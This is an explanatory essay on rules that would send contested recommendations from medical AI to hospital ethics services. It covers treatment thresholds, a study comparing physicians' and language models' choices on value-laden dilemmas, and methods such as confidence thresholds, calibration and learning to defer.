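# Ethics Review Triggers for Contested Recommendations from Medical AI

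## Medical decision aids, ethics services and the case for a trigger

Hospitals use software to estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year, detect tumours on scans and recommend treatments. Some of the software's recommendations depend on value judgments as well as medical facts, such as how much suffering a few more weeks of life are worth, and a clinician, a patient and an ethicist might judge this differently. An ethics review trigger is a rule that marks such a recommendation with a flag and sends it to the hospital's ethics advisers. It connects computerised decision support with hospital ethics consultation, two practices that developed separately and still have little contact.

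### Decision aids

A decision aid is software that gives a clinician an output about a specific patient, such as a recommendation, risk estimate or warning, while a human makes the decision. Legal definitions of decision support draw the boundary differently. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of the US acute care hospitals surveyed had predictive AI in the electronic health record in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of those hospitals, more than 90% used it to predict the course or risks of inpatients, and about 45% used it to recommend treatments.

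A mortality score, a typical risk score, uses diagnoses, laboratory results and other items in the record to estimate the probability that a patient will die within a set period. A high score may prompt the team to raise palliative care, which aims at comfort and quality of life. Kusterbeck (2025) reports in *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults* that many hospitals are introducing these scores. She describes interviews with 45 palliative care providers at four academic centres, who saw the scores as a form of screening for the end of life. Even a number alone raises policy questions, and Matthew DeCamp, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Colorado, asks whether everyone with access to the record should see the score or only the palliative care team.

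An image reader takes a picture, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a finding. Such machine learning tools compete with specialists in radiology and dermatology and sometimes outperform them, as Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023) noted in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* The finding is usually right or wrong, and a biopsy can often show which. The output is uncertain when the data or the model do not settle whether the finding is right. An output is contested when informed people would accept or reject it depending on their values, even if they agreed on every fact.

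Language-model advisers produce contested outputs more readily, because they take a question in ordinary prose and write back a plan. An oncologist might ask one which chemotherapy gives a patient the best chance of living until a particular date. Kusterbeck reports a similar hypothetical case, which Benjamin Collins of Vanderbilt University Medical Center and his colleagues wrote to prepare ethicists for AI. In it, the tool recommends an uncommon regimen, nobody can tell what information the choice is based on, and the clinicians must decide whether to offer it. A written answer can also move from prognosis to advice within a sentence, and a busy reader may miss the value judgment in between. In 2024, 31.5% of American hospitals had generative AI in their record system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, but that figure covers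 every use of the technology, so it overstates how many used it for advice.

### What a clinical ethics service does

A hospital's clinical ethics service is a committee or group of consultants that advises on moral questions in the care of individual patients. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) is the consultants' professional body in the United States. The review draft of its standard, *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants, 3rd ed*, defines case consultation as a response to people who seek to resolve "uncertainty or conflict regarding value-laden concerns" in the care of a specific patient in real time. ASBH has since published the finished edition. The consultants read the record, talk with the staff and the patient or family, separate disputed facts from disputed values, and explain which options are ethically acceptable and why.

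Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, surveyed a random sample of general hospitals in 2017 and 2018 and estimated that 86.3% had an ethics consultation service. Most used small teams for consultations. Nearly half of the people who did the work were physicians or nurses, a fifth were social workers or chaplains, and only 8% had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics. On average, the services recommended a single best course of action in 46% of cases and described a range of acceptable ones in 50%.

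The American Medical Association's code of ethics, in *10.7.1 Ethics Consultations* (2022), describes ethics consultants as "advisors and educators rather than decision makers". Under this guidance, nobody has to accept their recommendation, but a physician who departs from it should explain why. For triggers, ethics review means that an ethics consultation service of this kind considers a flagged case.

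Medical ethicists commonly discuss cases in terms of four principles formulated by the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Respect for autonomy means letting informed patients make decisions about their own care. Beneficence means acting for the patient's good, nonmaleficence means avoiding harm, and justice means distributing care and its burdens fairly. The framework does not rank the principles in a fixed order, so naming them does not settle a case in which they conflict.

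Doctors request most ethics consultations. *Is there a need for a clear advice?*, an analysis of 243 consultations at a university hospital between 2008 and 2019, reports that physicians made 81% of the requests, relatives 9.5% and nurses 4.9%. One request came from a patient. The consultations are usually about whether to continue treating someone very ill. *Clinical ethics case consultation in a university department of cardiology* covers 24 requests in a German department, 22 of them made by physicians. Twenty of the patients lacked the capacity to decide, and in 18 cases the main reason for the request was uncertainty about whether the likely benefit of a treatment outweighed its harm. Only three requests arose from a disagreement between staff and patient about the best option.

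### Why waiting for a request may not be enough

Ethics services depend almost entirely on someone requesting a consultation. Every hospital in the survey by Fox and colleagues let anyone involved in a case request one, so a lack of formal access does not explain why many people who encounter ethical problems never ask. *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* reports a staff survey at UCSD Health, an academic medical centre in California, in which 92% of responding physicians and 85% of responding nurses had encountered an ethical dilemma, but only 51% and 35% respectively had ever requested a consultation. Only 10% of physicians and 5.5% of nurses responded, and those who did were probably more interested in ethics than their colleagues, in which case the true rate of requests is lower still.

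How often hospices use ethics consultation seems to depend on familiarity as well as need. In *Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams*, about 41% of hospices with a trained ethics consultant on the team held six or more consultations a year, compared with 23% of those without one.

Collins and his colleagues searched for ethics consultations involving an AI system so that they could analyse the issues raised. They found none, although their institutions had a fair number of AI systems in place. Collins told Kusterbeck that issues "may be coming up and are just not making it into consults." It is also possible that clinicians were settling the questions well enough by themselves, or that the tools then in use seldom raised any. The search does not show which explanation is correct, and it predates much of the spread of language models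 in hospitals.

Some ethics teams look for cases without waiting for a request. *Two Approaches of 'Proactive Consultation'* describes consultants who review the records of all patients in the emergency and intensive care departments every week. They check whether patients and families have adequate information, look for problems in how the team is making decisions, and contact the staff when they see a dilemma that the team cannot resolve alone. They had done more than 100 of these reviews in three years. Their weekly review is a trigger run by people instead of software, since a rule determines which cases they examine. It fits poorly with the ASBH definition, under which a consultation answers a specific request. To meet that definition, an automatic flag would need someone to make a request based on it, or a hospital policy that treats the flag as a request.

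### Two bodies that do other work

A doubtful AI recommendation might seem to belong with another hospital committee, such as the AI oversight committee, which approves, monitors and can withdraw AI tools. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI said a specific committee or task force was responsible for evaluating it, often alongside department leaders and others. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) released guidance that CHAI (2025) presented as a basis for internal governance. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, the guidance recommends a formal governance structure with policies for reviewing, procuring and implementing AI.

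The other is the research ethics board, known in the United States as an institutional review board, which examines studies on human participants before they begin. If a hospital wants to use a mortality score, the AI oversight committee decides whether it is accurate enough on the hospital's own patients to switch on. The research ethics board reviews the plan if researchers want to show the score to half of the doctors and hide it from the rest. If a score of 80% leads a family and a medical team to disagree over another week of intensive care, the case goes to the clinical ethics service.

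Clinical ethics services are more separate from research ethics review in some places than in others. In *Clinical Ethics Support Services Are Not as Well-Established in Forensic Psychiatry*, a survey of psychiatric hospitals, only 4% of the clinical ethics teams also dealt with clinical research. In Italy, however, ethics consultation spans clinical and research settings, as *Clinical ethics consultation among Italian ethics committee* (De Panfilis, Merlo and colleagues, 2019) describes. Communication between the bodies is also useful. If the same tool keeps producing the same dispute, the ethics service has found a fault in the tool or its settings, and only the AI oversight committee can act on that.

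### A proposal and a fictional patient

In March 2026 researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital, the Charité in Berlin and several other institutions set out a way to build ethical checks into medical AI. Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, write about agents, meaning systems based on language models that could make clinical decisions with little or no human supervision at the time. Three of their interventions bear directly on triggers:

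- An ethical reasoning module reviews the agent's decisions from an ethical viewpoint, exchanges arguments with it, and keeps an auditable record of the inputs, outputs, reasoning and trade-offs. The module could be part of the agent or separate software, and regulators would have to approve it.
- Human override conditions bring in a person when a decision crosses a clinical threshold defined in advance, such as a high-risk intervention or an irreversible outcome. A practitioner, the patient or a proxy can then question or reject the decision, and the system records who did so.
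- Institutional ethics committees get review tools, structured templates and training, so that they can assess an agent's decisions as rigorously as they assess those of human practitioners.

The other three are structured profiles of each patient's values and wishes, an open international collection of ethical scenarios for testing systems, and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised, time-limited deployments in real clinics.

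The proposal runs to about 1,500 words. It reports no trial and sets no values for the thresholds. The override conditions also call for "a human-in-the-loop", who may be the treating doctor, but the proposal does not make crossing a threshold a reason to call the ethics committee. Anyone who wants contested outputs to go to ethics review has to add that link. The authors warn that there may be too many documented trade-offs for committees to review without better tools.

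Bisson and colleagues give the example of a fictional 67-year-old with metastatic pancreatic cancer. First- and second-line treatments have failed, and the patient clearly wants aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis. The agent's inputs include this wish. It concludes from the record that third-line chemotherapy would add very little survival and cause considerable toxicity, and because the patient's general condition is declining, it recommends palliative care. They describe this as putting risk minimisation ahead of autonomy. In their alternative version, the agent gives the chemotherapy, and the patient suffers severe toxicity, declines fast and dies. They write that this course respects autonomy but fails on beneficence and nonmaleficence.

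If the system is a decision aid rather than an agent, the same recommendation appears on an oncologist's screen, and the oncologist must decide what to offer. The conflict then looks less clearly like one between autonomy and beneficence. Patients who can decide for themselves may refuse any treatment, but ASBH notes that they have no authority to demand treatment that is not medically indicated or appropriate. Much therefore depends on whether third-line chemotherapy is inappropriate for this patient or merely unpromising. "Very little survival" is a finding about the drug, but the patient and the oncologist may disagree about whether it is too little to be worth having, and the word "recommended" on the screen already reflects one answer.

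### The argument

The case for sending outputs like this one to ethics review has four premises.

1. Some outputs rest on value judgments that reasonable people make differently.
2. Staff or software can recognise these outputs in time.
3. Ethics review handles them better than the bedside team alone.
4. The gain exceeds the cost in delay, workload and false reassurance.

If all four premises are true, contested outputs should trigger ethics review. The argument fails if any one of them is false, and each has to be tested with quite different evidence.

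The cancer case makes the first premise plausible, since two oncologists could agree on the expected survival to the week and still advise differently. A critic can dispute how common such cases are. Some apparent conflicts of value are really disagreements about prognosis, and a second medical opinion would be more useful for those. The AMA's 1997 background report on consultation warned that an apparent ethical dispute may result from a misunderstanding or poor communication.

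A trigger could respond to the system's own uncertainty, the stakes of the decision, signs of ethical conflict in the case, or an objection from a clinician or patient. Any of these can miss contested outputs or flag harmless ones. The case for a trigger also depends on timing. In the German cardiology department, patients had been in hospital for a median of 12.5 days before anyone requested an ethics consultation. The strongest practical reason to involve software is that it could flag an output as soon as it appears, before the team has acted on it.

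The third premise compares an ethics service with the bedside team, which has the advantage of knowing the patient and the disease. In the cancer case, a consultant might find out what "aggressive" means to the patient after two failed treatments, and press the oncologist to say whether the objection to a third is medical or a view about what is worthwhile. A good oncologist might do both unprompted. Benzinger and colleagues write that ethics services have proven their value over time but that their quality is disputed.

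The hardest test for a trigger may be the burden it creates. The median American ethics service in the survey by Fox and colleagues handled three case consultations a year, and one flag a week would multiply that load by about seventeen. In hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, the median was one case a year, yet 59% of hospitals of roughly that size in the 2024 survey by Chang and colleagues used predictive AI. Delays from review would matter to a patient whose condition is worsening each week. A trigger could also give false reassurance, because an oncologist may assume that an unflagged recommendation raises no ethical question. That effect would be harder to measure because it arises in cases without a flag.

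## What makes a recommendation contested

The first premise of the case for ethics review concerns value judgments, but people also doubt recommendations for other reasons. The software may have misdiagnosed the patient, or research may not favour one treatment over another. A further test or a new trial can resolve those doubts, so only cases in which informed people would still disagree after settling every question of fact can support the premise.

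### Wrong facts, open evidence and different values

When an image reader misjudges a mole, the output is uncertain but not contested, because doctor and patient both want a melanoma removed.

Sometimes the facts about the patient are clear but the research leaves several options open. For example, two antibiotics may cure an infection equally often with similar side effects. Software could recommend either without making a mistake, and few patients would care which they received. *Prevention, surveillance, and early detection of hepatocellular carcinoma* applies the grading system of UpToDate, a clinical reference service, to liver cancer. In that system, a weak recommendation means that other approaches may be equally reasonable.

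People who agree on the facts can also disagree because of their values. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, compare two boys whose doctors are considering growth hormone. One is eight, very short for his age, and makes very little of the hormone because of a rare mutation, so treating him is uncontroversial. The other is 14, has always been at the 10th percentile for height, and has no known cause of short stature. His hormone level peaked at 8 in a stimulation test, which is low by the American standard (normal is above 10) but normal in many other countries (above 7). Experts disagree about that cut-off, but Yu and colleagues attribute at least as much of the controversy to the trade-off between risk and benefit. The dispute over the trade-off would remain even if every expert used the same cut-off. An endocrinologist may think that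 two years of daily injections, with rare adverse effects, are too much for little or no gain in adult height. The boy may think that even a possible two centimetres is worth it, and his insurer may weigh it differently again.

Guideline panels already sort their advice by how many informed people would take it. Many use GRADE, a system for rating evidence and recommendations. The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline* on failing lung transplants defines a strong recommendation as one that nearly all informed people would follow, and a conditional one as one that would suit most but not a substantial minority. The World Health Organization's definition of a weak recommendation, in *Transparent Development of the WHO Rapid Advice Guidelines*, adds that values and preferences probably vary widely.

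Labeling a recommendation "weak" or "conditional" comes close to marking it as contested, but the label does not show why the recommendation is weak. *Core GRADE 7* (2025) lists the balance of benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, and people's values as separate considerations. A panel can make a weak recommendation on high-quality evidence because preferences also count, as *Credible knowledge* points out. It can also make a strong one on poor evidence, for example when a treatment has a clear benefit and minimal risk, according to *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies*. A trigger that flagged every conditional recommendation would catch contested outputs along with many that are only uncertain.

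### The treatment threshold

People can contest a recommendation even when the estimate behind it is exactly right, as a short calculation using the treatment threshold shows. The threshold, which the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced in 1975, is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good choices.

The derivation in *The threshold model revisited* starts from four possible outcomes, since a patient may or may not have the disease and may or may not receive treatment. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. The benefit, B, is how much better off treatment leaves someone who has the disease. The harm, H, is how much worse off it leaves someone who does not. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings a gain of B with probability p and a loss of H with probability 1 − p. These balance when

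p × B = (1 − p) × H

and solving for p gives a threshold of H/(H + B). Treatment is the better choice above the threshold and the worse one below it. The version in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, 1/(1 + B/H), is the same formula and makes it plain that only the ratio of benefit to harm matters.

Suppose a decision aid correctly estimates that two patients each have a 20% chance of a serious infection, and that the drug for it can damage hearing. One patient considers missing the infection nine times as bad as taking the drug unnecessarily. With H at 1 and B at 9, the treatment threshold is 1/10, or 10%. The other patient, a violinist, considers missing it only twice as bad, so the threshold is 1/3, or about 33%. At a 20% risk, the expected net benefit of treatment is 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.0 for the first patient and 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 for the violinist. The first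 should have the drug and the violinist should not, even though the medical facts are the same for both, so any single recommendation for patients with a 20% risk will be wrong for one of them.

Better data would not resolve the two patients' disagreement. Even if the software could only place the risk between 15% and 25%, both would choose as before, because neither threshold falls inside that range. At a risk of 5% neither would want the drug, and at 60% both would, although their values would differ just as much. A recommendation is therefore contested when the risk estimate falls between the thresholds of informed people. The width of that band depends on the disease and the treatment.

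The band can be narrower than it first looks, because H and B depend on facts as well as values. Two doctors may arrive at different thresholds because they disagree about how often the drug damages hearing, which is a question for a pharmacologist. Thresholds also vary with the patient's condition. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment does more harm to a severely ill patient than to a mildly ill one, and that the threshold depends on how individual clinicians and informed patients weigh risks and benefits. A further test may end the dispute. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added a separate threshold for when to test before treating. If a safe test would move the violinist's risk from 20% to either 5% or 60%, the two patients' different values would no longer affect the decision, so it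 makes sense to run the test before calling an ethicist.

Much also depends on what the software displays. If it shows "20%", the doctor and patient can apply the patient's own threshold. If it shows "treatment recommended", someone, perhaps a developer, has already chosen a threshold, such as 15%. The violinist then receives advice that conflicts with her priorities even though every fact behind it is correct, and nothing on the screen would alert her doctor to the conflict.

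In principle the software could collect each patient's weights. Yu and colleagues describe methods that decision analysts use to do this, including the standard gamble. The analyst asks the patient to choose between a fixed number of years in poorer health and a gamble that gives either the same number of years in normal health or death. The analyst then varies the chance of normal health until the patient has no preference. If that happens at 90%, the poorer state has a utility of 0.9 for that patient. This takes time, so researchers usually rely on averages from population surveys. An average won't reflect the violinist's weights if most people are more like the first patient.

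### Fifty dilemmas put to doctors and language models

The two patients are invented, and the arithmetic shows only that contested outputs are possible. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) looked for such outputs in decisions by real physicians and by the language models that now give medical advice. They built 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable recommendations.

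In one case, a girl born at 25 weeks is still on a ventilator after two days and has severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could survive, possibly with severe disability, but it is too early to know how severe any disability would be. Her parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue. Several clinicians worry that the procedures and sedation are disproportionate. The physician must recommend either placing a new central line and continuing intensive care, or removing the breathing tube that day and giving comfort care. Hospital policy and state law allow both.

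GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, drafted the cases from conflicts described in the medical literature. An automated check then confirmed that the main tension in each draft came from values and not from a debate about effectiveness. Physicians reviewed 110 of the drafts that passed and rejected 60, often because the decision depended mainly on clinical evidence, or because the patient's capacity to decide or a relative's authority settled the matter. So physicians can tell an evidence question from a value question, and they found evidence questions that the automated check had missed.

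Twenty-five physicians practising in the United States then each chose a recommendation in every case, without seeing one another's answers. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option received more than 70% of the votes, so at least eight physicians disagreed with the majority.

To compare the physicians with the models, Chandak and colleagues used entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of answers is split. If a share q of the answers favours one option, the entropy is

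−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The entropy of a vote between two answers is 0 when all the votes agree and 1 when they split evenly. If q is the share of votes for the majority answer, the entropy is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). For a vote of 18 to 7, q is 0.72 and the two terms are 0.341 and 0.514, so the entropy is 0.855. That was also the physicians' median across the 50 cases. The middle half of the cases ran from 0.529, a vote of 22 to 3, to 0.943, a vote of 16 to 9.

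In January 2026, the researchers gave each case to 12 language models, ten times per model, with a setting that lets the answers vary. Eleven of the 12 had a median entropy of zero, so each gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians. The correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' averaged −0.005, where 0 means no relationship, and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across the models.

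Entropy measures disagreement between people among physicians, but for a model it measures inconsistency across repeated answers. A model that gives the same answer ten times may be giving the recommendation that 18 physicians prefer or the one that seven prefer, and its consistency doesn't show which. A trigger that relies on a model's own uncertainty could therefore miss a contested recommendation.

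Suppose 100 patients are in a situation that splits the panel 18 to 7. If members of the panel advised them, about 72 would hear one recommendation and 28 the other. A perfectly consistent model would give all 100 the same one. This has some merit, since a patient's treatment should not depend on which doctor is on duty. But the advice should vary with the patient's values, and the evidence that models' advice does so is mixed. Chandak and colleagues reworded the value-laden phrases in the cases for three models, and the recommendations changed in fewer than 9% of trials, compared with 3% when they reran the identical text. When they reversed a phrase, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other, 23% changed. They fairly conclude that the models respond more to values than to wording, but the models kept their original recommendation in more than three-quarters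 of the reversed trials. Some of that persistence may be reasonable, since reversing one phrase need not change which treatment is best.

The models might have been consistent because the instructions told them to pick an option. When the researchers removed that instruction for ten of the models, about 99% of the responses still recommended one of the two options. The written explanations were more balanced and usually mentioned values on both sides before settling on one. A doctor who read the whole answer, and not only the recommendation, would therefore often see that a conflict existed.

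Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each decision-maker gave to the four principles. They marked whether each option promotes, violates or has no effect on each principle, then calculated which weights best explained the choices. The table shows the results for the physicians as a group and for four of the models, including a newer OpenAI model tested in July.

| Share of weight (%) | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
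|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7 | 28.6 | 14.8 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2 | 35.5 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5 | 21.8 | 52.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 67.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 12.0 | 68.7 | 13.3 | 5.9 |

Eight of the original 12 models differed from the pooled physicians no more than individual physicians often did. The other four, from OpenAI, xAI, Moonshot AI and Perplexity, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the weight. Estimates for individual physicians ranged from 17% to 81%, though these are rough because each physician answered each case only once.

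The weights are the weakest part of the study. Eight physicians marked the options again without seeing the original marks, and on average any two of them agreed on only 59% of the marks. The new marks changed the top-ranked principle for six of the 12 models, but changed the order of the models by distance from the physicians only a little. A different statistical method raised the physicians' weight for autonomy from 43.7% to 55.8%. The votes support the claim that reasonable people decide differently, and they do not depend on the marks or the weights.

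Even the votes are open to some doubt. The panel was a convenience sample of unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres in one country. They chose an option but were not asked to estimate a prognosis, so two physicians may have disagreed about the newborn because one expected a worse disability than the other. The cases also excluded compromises that doctors use in practice, such as trying a treatment for a limited time. With those options, the physicians might have agreed more.

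The study cannot show how often contested outputs occur, because the researchers selected cases for their difficulty. A ward's everyday recommendations would include far more that nobody disputes. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with GPT-5.2 in six of the 50 cases, so a hospital that updates its software could change the advice in some contested cases without anyone deciding to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol was also more consistent, giving at least nine matching answers out of ten in 92% of cases, compared with 80% for GPT-5.2.

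### If every medical decision involves values

A critic can accept all of this and still object that every output counts as "contested." Yu and colleagues give an example that supports the objection, the estimated glomerular filtration rate, a measure of kidney function that laboratories calculate from a blood test. Its developers chose whose data to use and decided that the goal was accuracy against a direct measurement. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to improve accuracy, but major hospitals began to challenge it in 2020, partly out of concern that it delayed eligibility for transplants. A national task force then recommended an equation without race. The critic would argue that if values shape even this number, they shape every output in the hospital, so a trigger for contested outputs would flag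 everything.

The objection confuses decisions that involve values with decisions on which people's values lead to different choices. Doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, and they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start toxic chemotherapy. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* uses both as examples of thresholds that clinicians apply intuitively. Each threshold reflects a firm judgment about which mistake is worse, and few informed people would want it moved far. Similarly, treating the eight-year-old with growth hormone involves the value of normal height, but no one in the case disputes it. Under the definition, an output is contested only if informed people would in fact differ on whether to accept it, and for many outputs they would not.

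This reply makes contestedness a matter of degree, so somebody has to decide how much disagreement is enough. With a 70% cut-off, 24 of the 50 cases count as contested. If three dissenters among 25 were enough, about three-quarters of the cases would. The critic will point out that choosing a cut-off is itself a value judgment, but a hospital can make that judgment once and publicly. Guideline panels already do something similar when they separate strong recommendations from conditional ones. A cut-off does disadvantage patients with unusual values, because a recommendation can fail them even when 24 out of 25 people would accept it.

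The kidney equation shows a limit that the reply does not remove. Its adjustment affected every Black patient whose kidney function a laboratory estimated, yet no single result looked disputable on the screen. Flagging individual outputs would not have found the problem. That responsibility belonged to the people who approve and monitor the tool, and they would need to know what judgments it contains. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a trade press article, describes a proposal to label each AI tool with how it behaves on a library of value-sensitive cases. The label might show, for example, that a tool's recommendations tend to match the choices of most insurers rather than those of most patients.

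A more practical objection is that most contested outputs do not need an ethicist. The violinist can answer the question by telling her doctor how much her hearing matters to her. The transplant guideline likewise advises clinicians to take time for shared decision-making on conditional recommendations, so that the choice reflects the patient's values. When a patient can take part in that conversation and the choice mainly affects them, a flag should prompt the doctor to have it.

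Ethics review is more useful when that conversation cannot settle the matter. The newborn cannot say what she wants, and her parents and clinicians disagree about what is good for her. Most of the patients in the German cardiology department's ethics consultations could not decide for themselves either. Sometimes the patient's view is clear but other people have a legitimate say, as when two patients need the last intensive care bed. The patient with pancreatic cancer falls somewhere in between, because the patient's wish is clear but the oncologist would have to agree to prescribe the drug.

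## Flags based on the system's own uncertainty

The second premise of the case for ethics review is that staff or software can recognise contested outputs in time. Many decision aids already estimate how likely each output is to be correct, and a hospital could send a case to a human whenever that estimate is low. The rules that researchers have built on this idea are designed to flag uncertain outputs, so they would flag contested outputs only if those also get low estimates.

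### Confidence thresholds

A program that reads chest X-rays typically assigns a probability to each finding it can report. Its confidence is the probability of the finding it selects as its output. Under a confidence threshold, the program displays the output only if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise it abstains (withholds the output) or defers (passes the case to a human).

The best threshold depends on what a review costs. The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked this out for machines that read printed characters, and engineers call the result Chow's rule. Let E be the cost of acting on a wrong output and R the cost of a review, and suppose that the reviewer always finds the right answer. Displaying an output with confidence p then costs (1 − p) × E on average, while a review costs R. Displaying it is cheaper when

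(1 − p) × E < R, or p > 1 − R/E

If a wrong finding does as much harm as wasting 50 hours of staff time and a review takes five hours, the confidence threshold for review is 1 − 5/50 = 0.9. An output with a confidence of 0.93 goes on the screen, and one at 0.85 goes to a radiologist. An ethics consultation that took 20 hours would lower the threshold to 0.6, so longer reviews lead to fewer flags. If the radiologist is wrong 5% of the time, each review also carries an expected harm equal to 2.5 hours of staff time, which lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.85.

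Setting E at 50 hours is a value judgment, since a hospital more worried about missed cancers would choose a larger E and flag more scans. But that judgment is about how bad a mistake is, and the rule still assumes that everyone could agree on what counts as one.

### Calibration

Chow's rule works only if the confidence figures are accurate. A system is calibrated if 90% of the outputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.9 turn out to be correct, and likewise at every other level. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, write the condition as

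P(ŷ = y | c = p) = p

where ŷ is the system's answer, y the correct answer and c the stated confidence. To measure how far a model falls short, they sort its answers into ten bins by confidence and compare accuracy with average confidence in each. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a system gives 60 outputs a confidence of 0.95 and 40 a confidence of 0.75. If 48 of the 60 are correct, their accuracy is 0.80. If 30 of the 40 are correct, their accuracy matches the stated 0.75. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Even with this seemingly small error, a threshold of 0.9 would put all 60 overconfident outputs on the screen, 12 of them wrong. By the figures above, those 12 mistakes do 600 hours' worth of harm, while reviewing all 60 outputs would have taken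 300 hours.

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested two recent models on medical questions. They asked GPT-6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, to state a probability for each answer option. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, writes no text and only assigns probabilities to options that the user supplies. The table shows the effect a threshold of 0.9 would have had on 1,373 examination questions and on 915 difficult diagnoses from published case reports. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

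| Model and task | Accuracy | Answers flagged (confidence below 0.9) | Share of errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, examination questions | 82.7% | 6.8% | 24% |
| Jev, examination questions | 74.8% | 47.1% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Sol, difficult diagnoses | 82.4% | 28.9% | about 64% |
| Jev, difficult diagnoses | 59.8% | 82.7% | about 90% |

On the examination questions, 180 of GPT-6 Sol's 237 errors came with a confidence of 0.9 or more, so the threshold would have let three-quarters of its mistakes through. Jev was much better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.063 against 0.146, but its threshold would have sent almost half of the questions to a human. When the researchers accepted only the most confident half or so of each model's answers, both were about 94% accurate. GPT-6 Sol's confidence was therefore consistently too high but still separated better answers from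 worse ones, and a hospital could correct for that by raising the threshold. The hospital would need its own cases with known answers to decide how far to raise it, because the 0.9 threshold caught 24% of GPT-6 Sol's errors on one task and about 64% on the other.

The models did worse when the correct response was to admit ignorance. For 162 of the examination questions, the right choice was "I don't know or cannot answer." Jev chose it for 10.5% of them and GPT-6 Sol for 8.6%. In a separate test on 500 research abstracts, the correct answer to 55 questions was "maybe" because the evidence was inconclusive. Each model answered "maybe" to only about a quarter of those 55 and usually answered yes or no instead.

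Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested five older models, including GPT-5, for the same weakness using 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. They replaced the correct answer to each question with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer." The models differed widely in how often they chose it, and some still gave wrong answers with high confidence. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared how doctors and models graded answers to clinical questions when they could decline to judge. The doctors declined more often as the questions got harder, while the two models whose grades came closest to theirs never declined.

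A new training method in *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) cut the share of answers that were wrong but highly confident from 17.4% to 3.1%. The test covered only 50 cases, with five answers to each.

A model that is well calibrated at one hospital may be poorly calibrated at another. Suppose a model was trained at a clinic where 20% of patients had a certain disease, and it correctly gives a particular X-ray there a 50% probability. The image has raised the odds of disease from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four. In a screening programme where 5% of people have the disease, the same image raises the odds from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%. The model will still output 50%, because nothing in the image shows that the disease is rarer in this group. A different scanner or an older population can distort the probabilities less predictably, because the images themselves look different.

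### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold ignores the reviewer's abilities. Some X-rays are so poor that a radiologist would do no better than the software, and sending them on wastes time. Learning to defer deals with this by training a second model, often called a rejector, on past cases to predict who will do better. If a(x) is the probability that the software is right about case x, h(x) the probability that the clinician is right, and c the cost of the clinician's time on the same scale, the case should go to the clinician when

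h(x) − c > a(x)

Suppose the software refers a case to a radiologist only when the radiologist's chance of being right is more than 0.05 higher than its own. For a blurred X-ray, the software might have a 0.70 chance of being right and the radiologist 0.72, so the software keeps the case. For a clear X-ray with an unusual shadow, the chances might be 0.85 and 0.95, so the case goes to the radiologist. Referring cases whenever the software's confidence is below 0.8 would have done the opposite in both cases.

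The best-known medical example is CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023. CoDoC needs only the confidence score from an existing AI image reader, so a hospital can add it to a product it cannot alter. From past cases with known outcomes, it estimates how often the image reader and the clinicians were right at each score, and it defers to the clinicians at scores where they do better. A setting between 0 and 1 sets the weight of missed disease relative to false alarms.

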